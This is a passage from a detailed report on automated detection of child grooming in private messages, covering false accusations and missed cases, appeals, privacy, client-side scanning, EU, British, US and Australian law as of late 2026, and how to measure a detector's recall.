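
For grooming, it would also help to mark the few messages that suggest an offence or a planned meeting, so that an officer who receives a log of 2,000 messages doesn't have to repeat the moderator's work.

### What has changed since the Stanford study

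In 2024 companies had to keep reported material for only 90 days, and had often deleted it by the time police asked for more. The Stanford researchers wanted at least 180 days and preferably a year. The REPORT Act, which became law a few weeks after they published, extended the period to a year. *The CyberTipline* explains that the Act also addressed the liability of cloud companies that work for NCMEC. Restrictions on cloud services had made it harder for NCMEC to use machine learning to sort reports. In July 2024, *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) described several key improvements.

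NCMEC has also let platforms bundle related reports, so one viral video no longer has to produce thousands of separate cases. Roblox's "informational" label serves the same purpose for chats that may be less urgent. In November 2026, OpenAI began offering authorised child-safety units a tool that helps them review long chat logs and build timelines. The tool links each finding to the original material, which matters because an officer who relied on a summary alone could repeat a mistake by the platform.

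The same Act that gave police more time also added to their workload by requiring companies to report enticement. It is unclear whether officers reach urgent cases sooner than they did in 2024. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint*, a set of policy proposals from April 2026, still treats faster action on reports as a goal.

German police are under similar pressure. The headline of Patzig (2026), *KI treibt Jugendporno-Fallzahlen auf Rekordhöhe*, describes investigators as reaching their limits. They also lose some cases to delay. If a platform takes weeks to file a report, the internet provider may no longer have a record of who used the IP address, which may make the report useless. heise's *Sexual abuse* reports that the federal police can identify a suspect from 75% of leads, and that their president, Holger Münch, expected this to rise to 95% if providers had to keep IP address records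 for three months.

### Why Germany's 48% is not an error rate

The German federal police, the BKA, check whether a report from NCMEC describes a crime under German law, then identify the responsible local force and pass the case to it. BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendlichen 2024* (2025) records 205,728 reports for 2024, or about 560 a day. Of these, 106,353 were relevant to criminal law and 99,375 (48.3%) were not.

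Opponents of message scanning often quote that last figure. One of them, MyPrivacy.blog, goes beyond what the police figures support when it calls this an "error rate" and describes all 99,375 reports as innocent personal content, such as beach photos and medical images.

One reason is that a correct alert can describe conduct that isn't a crime in Germany. DW's *Germany records rise in sexual violence against children* (2026) quotes Kerstin Claus, the federal commissioner against child sexual abuse, as saying that grooming 14- to 17-year-olds online is not currently a criminal offence. If a moderator in California correctly reports a man for grooming a 15-year-old in Cologne, the German police may have to count the report as not criminal.

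The reports also come from many sources, including hash matches, classifier warnings about new images, user complaints and chat reviews. A single percentage for all of them can't show how well any one detector works, and the published total has no separate figure for grooming.

Even if all 99,375 reports were a detector's mistakes, the 48.3% would reflect the detector's precision, not its false-positive rate. The false-positive rate depends on how many innocent items the companies scanned, and nobody has published that number. The rate would be about 0.01% if they scanned a billion innocent items, and about 0.0001% if they scanned 100 billion.

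The number of wrongful reports isn't necessarily small, though. Some reports that police count as criminally relevant concern people who meant no harm. The Bundesregierung's *Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder* (2025) gives two examples of cases that prosecutors may drop. In one, a phone automatically downloads an illegal image from a group chat. In the other, parents find abuse material on their child's phone and forward it to a teacher or other parents as a warning. The government doesn't know how many such cases prosecutors have dropped since a 2024 reform allowed it.

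A better statistic would separate these outcomes. MyPrivacy.blog also quotes Irish figures that partly do this. Of 4,192 reports, police confirmed 852 (20%) as exploitation material and marked 471 (11%) as false positives, leaving more than two thirds in neither group. Counting every unconfirmed report as an error would give an error rate about seven times as high as the police's false-positive rate.

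### People whom platforms wrongly accused

In August 2022 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times described the best-known case. A San Francisco father, identified only as Mark, had a toddler with a swollen groin, and a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. Mark's phone copied them to Google's servers, where software flagged them. Two days later Google closed his account. It also reported him, and the police obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and photos.

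The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't reach Mark, because he had used Google for both his phone number and his email. When Mark later sent Google the police report that cleared him, the company still refused to restore his account. That refusal is much harder to excuse than the original false alert, which was perhaps understandable because an image classifier has no information about a doctor's appointment.

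In July 2025 the BBC reported on three people whose Instagram accounts Meta had permanently disabled for alleged child sexual exploitation. Meta restored the accounts after the BBC contacted its press office. More than 100 other people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them, though not all for this reason. Meta declined to comment on the individual cases, so it isn't clear whether images, public posts or private chats led to the accusations.

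The police made the same kind of mistake in a 2026 case. Meister (2026), in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist*, reports that the German federal police accused a hosting company of distributing child sexual abuse material because of two legal YouTube videos. One was a documentary about the composer Hans Zimmer. Officers had apparently not checked the videos, and they admitted the error only after journalists asked.

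Mark's case involved photos, and the German case involved video. None of the three is a confirmed example of a grooming detector misreading a chat. This doesn't show that such mistakes are rare, because platforms seldom explain which system led to a ban, and few people want to tell a reporter that a company has accused them of child abuse.

A mistaken grooming accusation may also be harder to disprove than a mistaken image report. An investigator could clear Mark by looking at his photos and speaking to his doctor, but a person accused over a chat has to explain what they meant. An affectionate message from an uncle can look sinister to someone who has already seen it labelled as grooming.

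### Children whom platforms failed to protect

Lawsuits provide most of the public evidence about the opposite error. They usually contain allegations that no court has tested at trial, and they over-represent the most serious cases.

In *Doe v. X Corp.*, two young men alleged that a trafficker had tricked them into sending sexual videos when they were 13, and that the videos later appeared on Twitter. According to the complaint, one of them reported the material, and Twitter replied that it had found no violation. The company removed the videos nine days after the report, when a federal agent intervened. By then one post had about 167,000 views. In August 2025 an appeals court allowed claims that Twitter had been too slow to report the material to NCMEC and had made it too hard for users to report, but rejected most others. A moderator could close a report about a chat in the same way.

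In a lawsuit against Omegle, a site for talking live to strangers, the plaintiff alleged that the site had paired her at age 11 with a man in his late thirties, who then forced her to send him sexual images over about three years. In 2022 a judge in Oregon let her argue that the site's design was defective. The parties settled, and Omegle closed in November 2023. A warning or a better detector might not have helped much, because the service existed to put strangers together in private.

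Other victims have had less success in court. A Texas teenager alleged that one of his teachers had used Snapchat to groom him when he was 15. The courts held that US law protected Snap from liability for its users' messages, and in July 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Louisiana used a different argument when it sued Roblox in August 2025, alleging that the company put growth ahead of basic protections for children.

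These cases show how unequal the harms of a missed grooming case and a wrongful ban can be, though not how often monitoring systems miss grooming. A wrongful ban is serious and sometimes ruinous, but a platform can reverse much of the damage. It can't undo the three years of abuse that the girl in the Omegle case suffered. This difference is a good reason to review doubtful alerts quickly and use temporary measures freely, but not to ban or report people on weak evidence. A short pause can protect a child without branding an innocent adult as an abuser.

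### Teenagers, relatives and coaches

Innocent people are most likely to trigger grooming alerts when their ordinary conversations share features with grooming. A teenage couple may exchange sexual messages, ask for secrecy and arrange to meet. If one of them turns 18 a few months before the other, software that relies on registered ages may start treating them as an adult and a child. A moderator who reads only the latest 50 messages could make the same mistake, so the alert should show how long the two have known each other and how old they were when they met.

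Conversations between young people can still be harmful. Münch told DW that German grooming suspects are about 24 on average and their victims just under 12, and that teenage suspects tend to act out of boredom. A 17-year-old who pressures a 12-year-old needs to be stopped. For two 16-year-olds in a relationship, a private reminder about sharing images is usually enough. If they have already exchanged sexual images, a US platform may have to report them even though both agreed, because the law on such images covers anyone under 18.

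A clumsy response to an alert can also reveal an LGBT teenager's sexuality or gender identity. A message to a parent about "sexual contact with another boy" could put a child at risk at home, whether or not the alert was correct. Warnings should go only to the teenager, in neutral words that don't describe the conversation, in case someone else sees the screen. When serious danger means a moderator must involve an adult, a child-protection specialist may be safer than a parent. Suspension also does more harm to a teenager whose only supportive friends are online. No published study seems to have measured whether grooming detectors flag LGBT teenagers more often than others.

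Relatives, teachers and coaches also have good reasons to message children privately and arrange to meet them. "I'll pick you up at six, don't tell Mum" may be about a surprise party. But exempting adults whom a child already knows would be dangerous, as the Snapchat suit and the research cited by Zhang and colleagues show. A confirmed family or team connection can lower the risk score for ordinary plans, but it shouldn't cancel out sexual messages or pressure to keep a relationship secret.

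The consequences for these adults extend beyond the platform. A coach who is reported to the police may lose his job during the investigation, even if it ends with no charge. Before the platform files a report, a second moderator should look specifically for an innocent explanation, such as a team schedule or a parent who is also in the chat. If an offence still seems likely, the platform has to file the report.

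### An appeal that can correct mistakes

EU law requires many platforms to offer some form of redress, but an appeal process can still fail people like Mark. An effective appeal begins with a notice explaining what the platform did, which rule it applied, whether the evidence was a message or an image, and whether software or a person made the decision. "You violated our child safety policy" is too vague for an innocent person to answer. The platform can describe the suspicious conduct without revealing a child's complaint or the detector's settings. If notice would endanger a child or an investigation, a senior member of staff may need to delay it and set a date to review the delay.

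The appeal should go to a reviewer who had no part in the original decision and reads the conversation before seeing the first moderator's conclusion. The user should be able to add context, such as proof of a family relationship or a doctor's letter. A reviewer who only checks whether the first moderator followed the procedure won't correct a mistake caused by reading too little of the chat.

In the earlier example, even with a second review before any action, the platform still acts against about 12 innocent people and 89 offenders a day. Suppose all 101 appeal and the new reviewers are right 95% of the time. They will clear 11 of the 12 innocent people but also about four of the offenders. At half an hour each, the appeals take 51 hours a day, enough work for nine moderators. Because some offenders will get their accounts back, there is reason to limit restored accounts' contact with unfamiliar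 children for a while, though these limits would also affect innocent users.

Appeals also need a deadline, because a person can lose a business, a phone number or years of family photos while waiting. A few days seems reasonable for most accounts. If the platform misses the deadline, the case should go to a named senior decision-maker. Restoring every overdue account automatically would be too risky in grooming cases.

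The share of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many bans are wrong. Snap reversed about 6.5% of the child-exploitation locks that users appealed. This might mean that most of its decisions were right, or that its reviewers rarely changed their minds. An outside check of a random sample of rejected appeals would help show which. The figure also leaves out innocent people who never appealed.

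If the platform has already sent NCMEC a report, it should restore the account and also send a correction that identifies the original report, explains the mistake and asks NCMEC to forward the correction to every police agency that received the case. The police may still want to investigate, and the platform should keep the evidence for as long as the law requires. When investigators clear someone, as they cleared Mark, the platform needs to hear about it and should reopen the appeal.

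Companies increasingly share warnings with each other. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme run by the industry group Tech Coalition, which lets companies exchange signals about child exploitation. Sharing can help one platform find an offender whom another has banned, but it can also spread a false accusation. A company that reverses a decision should therefore withdraw any signal it shared and ask the companies that acted on it to review their own bans.

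## Deciding which private messages may be scanned

Software has to process a very large number of innocent conversations to find a few that involve grooming, and moderators have to read some of the innocent ones. How much a platform may read depends partly on its own choice and partly on the law, which is least settled in the EU.

### What users give up

In the million-conversation example, SCoRL would scan every conversation and send moderators about 4,770 innocent ones a day, or 1.7 million a year. If false alerts were random, a child who had 20 conversations a month would have a 68% chance of a moderator reading at least one of those conversations within a year.

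Software that scores a message and then discards it intrudes less than a stranger who reads it. But users still have to trust the company not to store the score, lower the threshold or scan for something else. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), which contains the EU's current rules, acknowledges in its preamble that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users.

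People may also say less if they think someone is watching. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. That study can't show how much a teenager would hold back in a game's chat. But teenagers are most likely to avoid subjects such as sexuality or violence at home, which they often most need to talk about.

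Victims of abuse have a particular need for confidentiality. In its text, the European Parliament calls confidentiality a prerequisite for secure communication between victims and a trusted adult, a support organisation or a lawyer. A girl who tells a friend what a man did to her may use words that a grooming detector looks for, so her conversation is more likely than most to reach a moderator. This would bring help to some victims, but others would lose control over who knows about the abuse.

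Stored alerts can also leak. In October 2025 Discord said a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, including some sent to prove their age. A leak of flagged chats could do more harm, because it would expose children's intimate conversations and suspicions about named adults, most of them innocent. Even without a leak, a company might reuse the messages to train other products, or police might ask for them in an unrelated case.

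The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects children from arbitrary interference with their privacy and correspondence, as well as from sexual exploitation. On a platform popular with children, many of the innocent conversations that moderators read will be theirs, so it is misleading to describe the choice as adults' privacy against children's safety.

### Seven ways to look for grooming

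| Approach | What the company learns | What it can detect | Does it work with end-to-end encryption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading all messages on the server | The content of every conversation | Grooming by anyone, including early signs | No |
| Metadata only | Who contacts whom, when and how often | Unusual patterns of contact | Yes, if the service keeps the data |
| Children's accounts only | The content of chats that involve a known child | Grooming of children whose age is on record | No |
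| Suspects only | The content of chats by people already under suspicion | Repeat offending and further victims | No |
| On-device warnings that report to no one | Nothing | Any signs that software on a phone can recognise | Yes |
| Client-side scanning that reports | The content that the phone flags | The same signs | Yes, but flagged messages no longer stay between the people in the chat |
| User reports | The messages that a user chooses to share | Abuse that the user recognises | Yes |

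Even without message content, metadata can reveal a lot about a child, such as that they have contacted a helpline or a support group for gay teenagers. It is also weak evidence, because a moderator on an encrypted service who receives an alert about an adult's contacts can't read the conversations. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, a 3% chance of grooming was enough to justify pausing contact, but a ban required 62%. Metadata alone might often justify a pause but will seldom justify a ban.

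On an unencrypted service, metadata can help the platform decide which conversations to read. Suppose it picks out 2% of the million conversations, and these include half of the 100 grooming cases. If SCoRL reads only those 20,000, it raises about 49 correct alerts and 95 false ones, instead of 99 and 4,770. Precision rises from 2% to 34% and 980,000 conversations stay unread, but the system misses another 50 cases a day. (This assumes that SCoRL is as accurate on the selected conversations as on the rest.)

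Monitoring only children's accounts also reduces the number of messages read, but the platform has to know which users are children. In the earlier example, scoring only chats between registered adults and registered children left 90% of conversations unread and missed 44 grooming cases instead of 20. Better age checks would recover some of those cases, but they would require collecting documents or face scans that may leak. Monitoring only children's accounts would also give children less privacy than anyone else on the platform.

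Scanning only suspects' messages leaves most innocent people's messages private. It can reveal other children a known offender is contacting, but it misses a man with no record when he first approaches a child, because he isn't a suspect until something else, such as a user report, raises suspicion.

On-device warnings reveal nothing to the company. Apple's Communication Safety feature, for example, detects nude images on a child's phone, blurs them and offers help. A similar warning about grooming would give a child time to think, and no moderator would read the messages after a false alert. But an offender could continue with other children, and the company would never learn which warnings were right. Phones also limit the size of the detector. In Vogt and colleagues' 2021 test, the small version designed for phones did clearly worse than the medium-sized one, though phones have become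 more powerful since then.

User reports still work when messages are encrypted because the child's phone holds readable copies. When someone reports a contact on WhatsApp, the app sends the company up to five recent messages from that person. Five messages may be too few to show grooming, so a service could let the child add more.

Some encrypted services can also confirm that a reported message is genuine. The sender's app attaches a cryptographic seal to each message, and the server signs the seal without being able to read the message. If the recipient reports the message, the company can check the text against the seal, so nobody can frame another user with an invented message. But reporting doesn't help a child who doesn't yet realise that anything is wrong.

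### The dispute over client-side scanning

Client-side scanning became a major controversy in August 2021, when Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a list of known CSAM before uploading them to its cloud storage. If an account had enough matches, Apple would review them and report the user to NCMEC.

That October, Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and 12 other security researchers argued against the idea in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). The group included Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, who helped invent the cryptography that protects internet traffic. They objected, among other things, that software on a phone could examine anything stored there, including notes and photos the owner never meant to share, whereas a company's server can examine only what people send to it.

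Another objection is that a scanner built for one purpose can easily serve others. A company could search for political leaflets instead of abuse images just by changing the list, and users couldn't tell. A government could order that change once the software was on every phone. The researchers also warned that the scanner would give attackers a new target, and that offenders would have a copy of it to study. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, summarises their view as bulk interception spread across every device.

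These objections are stronger for grooming detection than for detecting known images. Outside experts could in principle inspect a list of confirmed images, but a grooming detector is a set of learned patterns that even its developers may struggle to explain. It also makes more mistakes than matching images against a list. At SCoRL's false-positive rate, an encrypted service with a billion conversations a day would send about 4.8 million innocent ones to the company daily.

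Child-protection groups reply that encryption without any scanning leaves victims unprotected, and that children also lose privacy when images of their abuse keep circulating. According to the anoni.net digest, the IWF argued in November 2025 that companies already match known images successfully while protecting users' privacy. Supporters also point out that messaging apps already check links on users' phones for signs of fraud. However, those checks warn the user and don't report anyone.

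The most detailed reply came from Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence and cybersecurity, in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They argued that designers could control many of the risks, for instance by having several child-protection organisations vouch for the list of images. Grooming detection has no such list to vouch for. For grooming they suggested a milder measure, a language model on the phone that warns the child and encourages them to report the conversation.

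That suggestion avoids the most serious problem, because no message leaves the phone unless the child agrees. A later update could still make the software report automatically, and many children would ignore the warning, but it seems the best available compromise for an encrypted service. Apple made a similar choice in December 2022, when it abandoned its photo-scanning plan and kept the warnings that are not reported to anyone.

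### The EU's first gap

The EU's ePrivacy Directive makes private communications confidential. Until 21 December 2020 it didn't cover internet messaging or webmail, so companies could scan them under general data protection law. A new definition then brought these services under the directive, and scanning without users' consent lost its legal basis.

Some game chat may fall outside these rules. The EU's telecoms code, which contains the new definition, excludes services in which messaging is only a minor feature of another service, and mentions online games as a possible example. The operator of a game with private messages and friends lists would be unwise to rely on this exclusion.

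Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU, while Google, Microsoft and some others continued. NCMEC later announced that its EU-related reports had fallen by 58% during the first 18 weeks. Campaigners have quoted this figure ever since as evidence of what happens when scanning stops.

The fall in reports is good evidence that scanning produces many of the leads police receive, but it doesn't show that 58% fewer children got help. In 2020 Facebook filed 20.3 million of the 21.7 million CyberTipline reports worldwide, so a decision by one company could change the total substantially. Facebook also found that more than 90% of the content it reported in October and November 2020 was the same as or very similar to earlier material, and that copies of six videos made up over half.

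The figure is almost useless for measuring grooming. Online enticement accounted for about 38,000 reports in 2020, less than 0.2% of the worldwide total. Even if every enticement report from the EU had disappeared, the overall number would hardly have changed.

### Expiry and revival in 2026

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a briefing note for member states' ambassadors, describes a temporary regulation that began to exempt voluntary scanning for CSAM and grooming from the directive in August 2021. In 2024, lawmakers extended the regulation until 3 April 2026, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it by another two years.

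The European Parliament wanted a much narrower exemption. It couldn't agree with the Council, which represents the member states, and on 26 March 2026 it rejected the extension. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that Catherine De Bolle, the director of the EU's police agency, expressed grave concerns the same day. The exemption expired on 3 April.

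Four technology companies, including Google, pledged to continue their voluntary measures anyway. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, calls this scanning illegal. EU lawmakers took much the same view in the July regulation, which explains that without an exemption or a national law, companies can't rely on general data protection law to scan messages. Because these companies kept scanning, the 2026 gap is a poor test of whether the 58% fall would happen again.

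In July the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its own position on the proposal that Parliament had rejected. Its briefing note had described such a step as unprecedented in those circumstances. This sent the text to a second reading, where Parliament can amend or reject the Council's position only with a majority of all its members. The German news site netzpolitik.org called the move a procedural trick.

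On 9 July Parliament accepted the revival but excluded end-to-end encrypted communications. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval on 23 July and said this exclusion didn't commit it to the same position on permanent rules. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 applies until 3 April 2028.

### What the regulation requires of a grooming detector

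The regulation allows companies to scan but doesn't require them to. A company that relies on it also needs a legal ground under general data protection law, and must meet these conditions.

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Risk factors | The detector may use only relevant key indicators and objective risk factors, such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child |
| Technology | It must be the least intrusive available, and must detect patterns without being able to deduce the substance of messages |
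| Errors | The company must keep them as low as possible and correct the consequences without delay |
| Human review | A person must confirm suspected grooming before the company reports it |
| Redress | Users must be able to complain to the company and go to court |
| Storage | The company may keep data on suspected abuse only as long as necessary, and never for more than 12 months |
| Prior checks | The company must assess the privacy risks and consult the data protection authority |
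| Exclusions | The exemption covers neither audio nor any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied" |

Companies that were already using a detector had a month to begin the consultation and have eight months before they must have completed it.

The rule about the substance of messages is hard to reconcile with newer detectors. A large language model that reads a whole conversation and explains why it looks suspicious can plainly deduce what the conversation is about. Even Sentinel's embeddings represent the meaning of messages, although its output is only a score. The final text, European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), refers to what the technology is able to do, so regulators may not accept an argument from a company that its system complies because it reveals only the score.

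The condition on errors sets no numerical limit. The standard is the state of the art in the industry, so a platform whose alerts are 98% false might comply if nobody can do better, but might break the rules a year later if a competitor released a much more accurate detector. The requirement for human confirmation keeps false alerts from going straight to the police, but moderators have to read them. This requirement covers reports and doesn't mention bans, though general data protection law restricts important decisions made by software alone.

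Under the regulation's preamble, companies are to delete data immediately when they find no suspected abuse and no longer strictly need it. A moderator who dismisses an alert may therefore be unable to keep the conversation in a case file for comparison with a later one. Recording a brief reason for the dismissal, without the messages, would keep some of the benefit of comparison, but the company would have to justify storing even that.

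The exclusion for encrypted chats probably also applies to their metadata. The ePrivacy Directive protects traffic data separately from content, and the regulation lifts both protections only for communications within its scope. A company would need another legal basis to look for suspicious contact patterns on an encrypted service.

### The fight over permanent rules

The temporary regulation is meant to apply until the EU agrees on a permanent law, which critics call "Chat Control". The Commission proposed one in May 2022, and Parliament and the Council have each rejected large parts of it. Their original negotiating positions differed on grooming and the role of judges.

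| | Detection of grooming | Approval by a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 2022 | Companies must look for it if they receive an order | A court or an independent authority issues each order |
| Parliament's position, 2023 | Excluded, with a review after three years | Required, and only for users or groups linked to abuse by reasonable suspicion |
| Council's position, 2025 | Companies may look for it voluntarily | Not required |

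The three institutions began negotiations, known as trilogues, in December 2025. By the end of June they had reached compromises on almost everything except detection, according to *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law* (Tar, 2026). In a sixth round on 29 September, they agreed on the tasks of a new EU centre against child abuse but not on the rules for private chats.

The Irish government, which holds the Council's rotating presidency, had suggested tying searches of private messages to "search plans". *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that companies would apparently use these plans to describe their technology and their safeguards against errors. A plan could cover particular parts of a service or, where possible, individual users. Germany's negotiators said before the meeting that they didn't know what the term meant, and opposed it.

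Member states disagree about whether companies may search messages for grooming. The anoni.net digest describes a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November, in which at least nine countries wanted companies to be free to search for known material, new material and grooming. France and Hungary treated grooming as a red line. Other countries supported searches for known and new material, and some wanted searches for known material only. In an earlier statement to the Council of the EU, Italy objected to searching chats for possible grooming.

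Parliament's negotiators want searches limited to specific users and known material, with a judge's approval. They argue anything broader would fail in court. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, said any text allowing mass surveillance would be unlawful (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). The Council worries that searches limited to individuals would find much less abuse than voluntary scanning does now. Some governments also doubt such searches are needed, because police can already request a suspect's data.

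Parliament's approach would largely rule out real-time monitoring. A court order can help investigators find other victims of a known suspect, but a judge can't approve a search before anyone has a reason to suspect the person. Even a quick court would struggle to help when grooming moves fastest. The Council's approach allows early detection, but it exposes everyone's unencrypted messages to software that companies choose, and regulators mostly check that software rather than each search.

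The EU's data protection authorities have opposed scanning for grooming since 2022. In a joint opinion on the Commission's proposal, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that such detection is highly intrusive, relies on probabilities and has error rates too high for a measure that affects everyone. They recommended removing grooming from the proposed detection orders. Most of this criticism still applies when scanning is voluntary, because the intrusion and the errors remain.

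The Council's own lawyers have similar doubts. Meister reports that they regard general searches of private communications as unlawful and rejected a compromise proposed in May 2026 because it still involved such searches. They saw no problem with voluntary scanning of public content. Critics say the Commission's 2025 evaluation of the temporary exemption gave no clear answer on whether the scanning was proportionate.

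Outside groups are just as divided. A coalition of children's rights organisations quoted by Eurochild wants the law to let companies look for every kind of child sexual abuse, including grooming, with no expiry date. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*, reports that the IWF warned the Irish government that children would be at risk unless negotiators agreed quickly. Nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* by Patrick Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law.

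### Where the talks stood in early December

Accounts of the negotiators' provisional agreement on encryption differ. Meister reported in June that it left encrypted content out of the law. According to the Council's briefing note ten days later, the law would cover encrypted communications but would not oblige companies to decrypt them or create access to them. Under the second version, a company might still be free to scan messages on users' phones before encryption.

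*Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that a leaked proposal from the Irish presidency at the end of November would remove the explicit protection of encrypted communications from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. It wants searches limited to known material and allowed only on concrete suspicion, with a judge's order against named suspects.

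Member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss the Council's negotiating mandate. Reuter reported that evening that important points remained open and that it was far from certain the negotiators would finish at their next session on 8 December. One idea under discussion was to keep voluntary scanning and add broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of the German campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft objected that it is no compromise to give the authorities both sides' measures when the dispute is over which to allow.

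If the talks fail, Regulation 2026/1881 continues to apply until April 2028. A platform can scan its unencrypted chats for grooming in the EU until then, but it would be risky to build a system that depends on the same permission afterwards.

### Britain, the United States and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to reduce the risk of grooming, but Ofcom's codes of practice can't recommend automated analysis of private messages. The codes address grooming largely through safer default settings, such as preventing strangers from sending direct messages to children.

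The Act also gives Ofcom the much stronger power to order a company to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse content, including grooming offences, in private messages. Ofcom must first obtain an expert report, and the technology must meet accuracy standards approved by the government. The law makes no exception for end-to-end encryption, although ministers said in 2023 that Ofcom would use the power only where technically feasible.

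US federal law lets companies decide whether to scan private messages. The reporting duty described earlier covers only cases they know about, and they have no general duty to look for more. A company that offers end-to-end encryption may therefore know of and report fewer cases. If a law ordered companies to search everyone's messages, those searches could become subject to the warrant requirement.

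Australia requires more. Industry standards that took effect in December 2024 oblige many messaging and gaming services to detect known CSAM where technically feasible, but don't require them to build a weakness into encryption. The detection duty doesn't cover grooming conversations. Separate government expectations cover unlawful and harmful activity more broadly, including on encrypted services. eSafety can't fine a company just for failing to meet them, but it can compel the company to report what it does to detect grooming.

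## Testing a system and judging its published results

A platform can measure a system's precision from its alert queue, but not its recall. Suppose SCoRL does worse on real children's chats than on decoy chats, and detects only 60 of the 100 grooming cases in a day's million conversations. Moderators would see those 60 cases and about 4,770 false alerts. They would see the same queue if SCoRL had detected 60 of 600 cases.

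### Sampling conversations that raised no alert

The most direct remedy is to read some of the conversations that the software did not flag. If one conversation in 10,000 involves grooming, a random sample of 10,000 contains one case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. If moderators take a sample of the same size only from conversations without an alert, the chance of it containing no cases rises to 67%, because SCoRL has already flagged 60 of the 100 cases and the other 40 are scattered among about 995,000 conversations.

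A sample with no missed cases is therefore weak evidence that the system misses few. If a sample of *n* conversations contains none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here, that allows for up to 300 missed cases a day, so recall could be anywhere from 17% to 100%. To find 100 missed cases, enough to estimate their number to within about 20%, moderators would have to read 2.5 million conversations. At two minutes each, this would take the whole team of 135 more than three months.

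Moderators can learn more from 10,000 readings if they sample most heavily just below the alert threshold, where missed cases should be most common. They then have to correct for having read a larger share of some score bands than others:

estimated missed cases = sum over all bands of (cases found × conversations in band / conversations read)

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Score band | Conversations | Missed cases | Conversations read | Cases found on average | Each case found counts as |
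|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 24 | 5,000 | 6 | 4 |
| Middle | 175,000 | 10 | 3,000 | 0.17 | 58 |
| Lowest | 800,000 | 6 | 2,000 | 0.015 | 400 |

Moderators would find about six missed cases instead of 0.4. But these would usually all be in the top band, so moderators would estimate 24 missed cases when the true number was 40, and recall of 71% when it was really 60%. If they happened to find one in the lowest band, it would count as 400 missed cases and estimated recall would drop to about 12%. A platform should treat the usual estimate of missed cases as a minimum. It could also use a second detector of a different design to choose part of the sample, since the first may give the most careful offenders its lowest scores.

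The people reading the sample will also miss some cases, because grooming is far rarer there than in the alert queue. Planting test cases in the sample can show roughly how many they miss.

Sampling intrudes heavily on privacy because reviewers read conversations that raised no suspicion, almost all of which are innocent. A sample of 10,000 exposes about twice as many innocent conversations as a full day of false alerts, and a sample of 2.5 million exposes the same number as 17 months of false alerts. Removing names and using a small separate team would reduce the intrusion, but strangers would still read the messages. Taking a small sample a few times a year, mostly of conversations scoring just below the alert threshold, seems easier to justify than continuously reading random ones. In the EU, a company would first have to establish that the law allows any such sampling.

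### Checking alerts against outside reports

User reports and police cases reveal some misses without requiring moderators to read more innocent chats. Suppose children's reports lead moderators to 50 confirmed grooming cases in a month, and the software had raised an alert in 30 of them before the child made the report. Recall for these cases is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 72%. The platform should not count alerts that came after the report, because by then the child had already found the problem.

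Recall for all grooming is probably lower than recall for reported cases, because children report what they recognise as wrong, and that may also be easier for software to detect. Police cases can include children who never complained, but they over-represent the most serious abuse and often arrive months later. By then the platform may have deleted the messages, although investigators may have a copy from someone's phone.

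The comparison has to use individual cases, as a recent dispute between NCMEC and Roblox over sadistic online exploitation illustrates. In this form of abuse, groups entice children into acts such as self-harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) quotes NCMEC as finding that Roblox had filed an "extremely low ratio" of reports about this abuse compared with the number filed by the public.

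That may be evidence of missed cases, but Roblox (2026) replied in April that NCMEC had supplied only totals, with no usernames to look up. It added that some offenders might do nothing on Roblox except suggest moving to another app, which the company probably couldn't report to NCMEC. Labelling may also explain part of the gap, since Roblox began marking reports as sadistic exploitation only in autumn 2025.

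In May, Roblox wrote that NCMEC was developing a way to share identifying details. The company could use them to check whether its software had missed a case, a moderator had dismissed it, or the abuse had happened elsewhere.

### Launching in stages

A platform should first test a detector on labelled conversations from its own users, which Sentinel 2.0's evaluation tools make easier. The next step is silent running, in which the detector scores live conversations and raises alerts without triggering any warning, pause or ban. A small team reads a random sample of the alerts to measure precision, handling time and how early the alerts come. If the team reads 500 alerts a day and 1.2% are correct, it will take about 17 days to collect 100 real cases.

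If a moderator finds a child in danger during silent running, the platform still has to respond as it would to a user's complaint.

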